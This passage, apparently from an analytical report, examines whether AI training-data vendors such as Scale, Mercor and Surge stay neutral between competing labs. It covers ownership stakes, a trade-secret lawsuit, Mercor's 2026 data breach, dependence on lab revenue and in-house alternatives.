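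Asplund gives the deal a larger role, arguing that it "pulled forward" Handshake's growth. In this account, a few big buyers dominate the spending, the vendors sell much the same service, and switching between them costs little, so a shock to one vendor can quickly send work to the others. That seems plausible for the summer of 2025, and Mercor could lose work the same way. Asplund also attributes Handshake's growth to Mercor's data breach in March 2026, after which Meta paused its contract with Mercor.

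## Are the vendors that gained the business neutral?

Mercor and Surge AI are both more independent than Scale, because no lab owns a large part of either. Ownership was the labs' main worry in June 2025, but it isn't the only risk. Mercor had a serious data breach in March 2026, and it gets almost all its revenue from AI model companies. Surge discloses so little that it is hard to judge on anything except ownership.

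Vendors use the word "neutral" loosely, and the industry has no standard test for it. One way to make it more precise is to split it into four conditions:

- No customer owns or controls the vendor.
- One customer's information doesn't reach another.
- No customer gets better treatment than the others.
- The vendor can afford to lose any one customer.

A vendor can meet some of these criteria and fail others. For example, it could in principle keep every secret even if a lab owns part of it, and having no lab among its owners doesn't prevent leaks.

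### Was a non-voting stake enough to keep Scale neutral?

Scale's defenders have a reasonable case. Meta's 49% stake has no voting rights, so Meta can't use it to appoint managers who would hand over a competitor's brief. Scale also promised separate systems and recusal rules. And Meta has a financial reason not to interfere with Scale's customers, since its shares lose value if other labs stop using Scale.

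But the votes reportedly went to Wang, who chairs Scale's board and builds models for Meta. The financial argument is also weaker than it looks. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, far less than the $14.3 billion Meta paid in a deal that brought it Wang, then Scale's chief executive. By hiring him, Meta had already put its own models ahead of Scale's sales to other labs. Scale therefore doesn't meet the ownership condition in a way that would reassure Google, even if its data barriers work.

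In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies warned that a minority stake can harm competition by giving the investor access to a company's sensitive information, even if the investor has no influence over the company. They also described rivals who stop dealing with a supplier after a merger, for fear that the merged company will use their information against them, and then have to settle for worse suppliers. Google's departure from Scale looks much like the first step in that process. But a court would want evidence of actual or likely harm before finding Meta's investment illegal, and Google had several other vendors to choose from.

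In *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, Hovde (2025) raised a similar concern about foreign investors. Hovde argued that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, could watch for investments in American data vendors that might give competitors access to valuable data.

### Who owns Mercor and Surge?

Mercor's three founders each own about 21% of the company, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Mercor's $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder's Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026). By that estimate, they own about 63% together. The investors Foody listed in November 2026 include venture funds such as Benchmark, Felicis and General Catalyst, but also Nvidia, Salesforce and Zoom.

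Some of these investors have ties to labs. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Salesforce and Zoom have invested in Anthropic. Nvidia is also a customer, since Mercor helps it develop its open-source models, according to The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor* and PYMNTS's *Nvidia Weighs Investment in Round Valuing Mercor at $20 Billion* (2026). Nvidia is therefore a part owner of Mercor as well as a customer that makes AI models.

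Nvidia's investment probably won't worry the labs much. The round was $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, so all the investors together bought less than 4% of Mercor. Labs had also accepted Nvidia, Amazon and Meta as smaller shareholders in Scale. The investment would matter more if Nvidia received a board seat or regular information about contracts, but Foody's announcement mentions neither.

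The founders' majority may leave few checks on their conflicts of interest, though. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that builds simulated software in which AI agents practise. Foody had already invested in it personally, according to *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026). That is mainly a concern for Mercor's other shareholders.

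Surge has the most neutral ownership. Edwin Chen started it with "a couple million" dollars of savings, according to Contrary Research, and still owned about 75% of it in 2025, according to *Feeding the machine*. That year Surge was discussing raising $1 billion at a $15 billion valuation, which would have given investors less than 7% of the company.

But ownership can change quickly. Labs were willing to use Scale until Meta bought 49% of it, and Chen or Mercor's founders could make a similar deal with another lab. Even if a customer stopped sending briefs after such a deal, the vendor's staff would still know what they had learned from earlier ones.

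### Scale's lawsuit against Mercor

Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling in federal court in California on September 3, 2025. Ling, Scale's former head of engagement management, had joined Mercor the month before, according to Gizmodo. Scale alleged that Ling downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies for a large customer, and shared them with Mercor, as Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reported. Scale said in the complaint that Mercor had recruited Ling hoping to get more work from a company that Scale called only "Customer A", according to The National (2025). Scale called the documents "a roadmap for unfairly competing" with it, according to Law360's *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025).

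Mercor replied that Ling had told it about old documents in a personal Google Drive, that it had never opened them, and that it was investigating. Six days earlier, it had offered to have Ling destroy the files. Mercor also said that it had hired many people from Scale but had no interest in Scale's trade secrets, according to TechCrunch's *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor*.

Scale has since dropped the case. The two companies may have settled, but neither has published any terms.

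The alleged documents were about Scale's plans for winning business, so the case isn't evidence that a lab's training data reached a competitor. Mercor's remark about hiring may matter more to the labs. Someone who worked on Google's projects at Scale could now be working on OpenAI's at Mercor, and would still know what Google had wanted even if the files were destroyed.

### The March 2026 breach

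In March 2026 attackers put malicious code into a widely used piece of open-source software and used it to reach Mercor. The company confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

The clearest claims about the leaked data involve Mercor's contractors. By late April, the company faced at least seven class actions over exposed personal information, including biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). One class action covered more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

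It is less clear whether the attackers also got the labs' training methods. The Next Web treated this as the most serious risk, but as of early April, Mercor had not confirmed the full scope of the breach, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. The screenshots alone could be a problem for the labs, because a contractor's screen during work might well show the task and its instructions.

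The labs responded differently:

- Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to two sources in WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). Contractors on Meta's projects couldn't log any hours until the work resumed, according to Claw Times.
- OpenAI kept its projects going while it investigated whether its own training data had leaked. It said that the breach did not affect its users' data, according to Benzinga.
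- Anthropic was also investigating, according to The Next Web, but Claw Times reported that it didn't respond to requests for comment.
- Google's response is unclear, but in July Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, still listed it as a customer, along with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Meta had not resumed work by July 22, according to 茄子, and neither company appears to have announced a restart since. Stopping was probably easier for Meta than for OpenAI, because Meta had Scale to fall back on.

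Mercor's independence from the labs did not prevent the breach. The labs' move away from Scale may have increased the possible damage, because a vendor that works for more labs holds more of their plans in one place.

### Does Mercor carry lessons from one customer to another?

Mercor openly says that it learns from its customers. In the November 2026 funding announcement, Foody wrote that working with both labs and ordinary companies gives Mercor an advantage because both use the same experts, evaluation methods and post-training systems, and that "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other."

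This could be harmless. If Mercor learns on a lab's project that two accountants often disagree about the same item, it can write clearer instructions for its next project at a bank without revealing anything about the lab. Consultancies and law firms also improve through practice, and their customers benefit.

But the line between general skill and a customer's secret isn't always clear. Suppose a lab pays Mercor to test five kinds of exercise and then orders thousands more of only one kind. Mercor's staff now have a good idea of which kind works. If they recommend it to a competing lab, that lab benefits from tests the first lab paid for, even though the staff shared no files and may not have broken any contract.

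Foody was writing about labs and ordinary companies, and a bank rarely competes with a lab. But lessons could pass between two labs just as easily through the same staff and evaluation methods, and the announcement doesn't explain what prevents this. The statement gives a lab reason to ask Mercor which staff work on its projects and what they may reuse, though it doesn't prove that anything has leaked.

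### Do all labs get the same treatment?

Meta kept buying from other vendors after it invested in Scale. Unnamed sources told TechCrunch in August 2025 that Meta's new AI division was using both Mercor and Surge, and Nolan still named Meta as a Mercor customer in April 2026. So a lab that left Scale for Mercor to get away from Meta still shared a vendor with Meta. Unlike at Scale, though, Meta was only a customer at Mercor, with no shares and none of its executives on the board.

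Mercor's work for Meta included a project called Musen, in which contractors analyzed videos for platforms such as Instagram and Facebook. VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* reports that contractors expected the project to last until December 2025, but Mercor ended it early and moved people to another project, Nova. Contractors complained that this cut their pay. Mercor said the change would give them "greater earning stability and consistent access to work". The episode shows that contractors bear much of the cost when a big project changes, but it doesn't show that Mercor treated Meta better or worse than other labs.

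A vendor can also serve a customer poorly without favouring another. Forbes reported that Mercor fired an early employee for embezzlement who had been the lead manager on its Anthropic account, one of its most important. According to several former employees, the manager had hired a brother and father as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. It isn't clear whether Anthropic lost money or received worse data. But if the report is right, Mercor's controls were weak even on such an important contract.

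Mercor also sells to Chinese companies and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese model developers as customers, according to two people quoted in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. On December 4, 2026, Kulikova (2026) relayed a Forbes story for the Russian news site RB.RU, reporting that founders of micro1 and Scale had criticized these sales. Foody confirmed that Mercor had Chinese customers but said they brought in less than 1% of its revenue, and he denied that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

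Less than 1% of Mercor's annualised revenue, as Sacra estimates it, would be under $30 million a year. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors, according to a Forbes figure cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). If both numbers are right, other American vendors make most of these sales, and Mercor's critics, who come from competing companies, have singled out a fairly small seller.

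A neutral vendor should arguably sell to every lab on the same terms. But OpenAI and Anthropic may not want a vendor that is neutral between them and their Chinese competitors, especially if its staff use what they learn on one project in the next.

### Can Mercor afford to lose a lab?

A vendor that depends on a customer will find it hard to refuse that customer a favour, such as first pick of the few available specialists in a field. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly $559 million of $614 million, came from AI model companies, according to 茄子.

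Mercor hasn't published each lab's share. If five labs had split the 91% evenly, each would have accounted for 18% of Mercor's revenue, about the same as the 17% of Scale's revenue that came from Google in 2024. The real split is probably less even, so Mercor's largest customer may well account for a larger share of its revenue than Google did of Scale's.

Mercor has already survived the loss of one big lab. Its annualised revenue kept growing during Meta's pause and reached $2 billion in June 2026. Mercor's costs also fall when it loses work, because it pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. A lab with an 18% share would have paid Mercor around $112 million in the first half of 2026. Without that lab, Mercor would have lost only about $37 million after contractor pay, and the contractors would have lost the rest.

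That was during a boom, however. Labs have cut their spending on data from time to time, according to Palazzolo, and vendors have responded by looking for customers in new countries and other industries. Mercor could probably replace one lab while the others were buying more. It would be in much more trouble if several cut back at once, which might happen because they all face the same changes in training methods.

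Mercor told investors that it expects to become less dependent on the labs. According to 茄子, it forecasts that AI startups and large companies will bring in more revenue than the labs by 2028, and that the labs' share will fall below a third by 2030. Its fundraising material names Citi, Blue Owl and Ramp as customers. But forecasts in fundraising material tend to be optimistic, and to meet these, Mercor would have to build a second business about as large as its current one within a couple of years.

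Scale stayed in business after Google began to leave, though Meta's promise to buy more has probably made Scale more dependent on Meta. Surge was profitable without outside investment, so it may be better able to turn down a demanding customer than a vendor that needs to impress investors. But Surge also sells mainly to labs and doesn't disclose how much each one pays.

### In-house teams and multiple vendors

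A lab that doesn't trust any vendor can hire its own experts. Its briefs, rubrics and prototypes then stay inside the company, and researchers can talk directly to the people doing the work. The lab still has to trust its employees, who may leave for a competitor, but it has more control over them than over a vendor's contractors.

The main disadvantage of in-house teams is that they are less flexible. A lab may need forty cardiologists for a month and then forty tax lawyers. A vendor can find them at short notice and spread the cost of recruiting and vetting over many customers, while a lab with permanent staff has to keep those employees busy or let them go. xAI built a large in-house team, then laid off about 500 of its annotators in September 2025 as it moved from generalists to specialists, Business Insider reported at the time. In-house teams therefore make the most sense for work that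 is both sensitive and steady, such as testing unreleased models.

Using several vendors is easier, and both Google and OpenAI were already doing it before the Meta deal. Each vendor sees only part of a lab's plans, and the lab can leave one without stopping its research.

But every extra vendor is another company that attackers could break into and another set of staff who might change jobs. The lab also has to check quality separately at each vendor, and two vendors may interpret the same brief differently. Splitting the work by subject limits what each vendor learns, because one that handles only medicine learns nothing about the lab's plans for coding. Sending the same brief to four vendors to compare prices tells all four what the lab wants, even though it may hire only one or two.

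A lab can also combine the two approaches. Its own staff could design the tests, grade the prototypes and keep the results, while vendors supply experts to write examples. The vendors would still learn which experts the lab wanted, but much less about how well the lab's model was doing.
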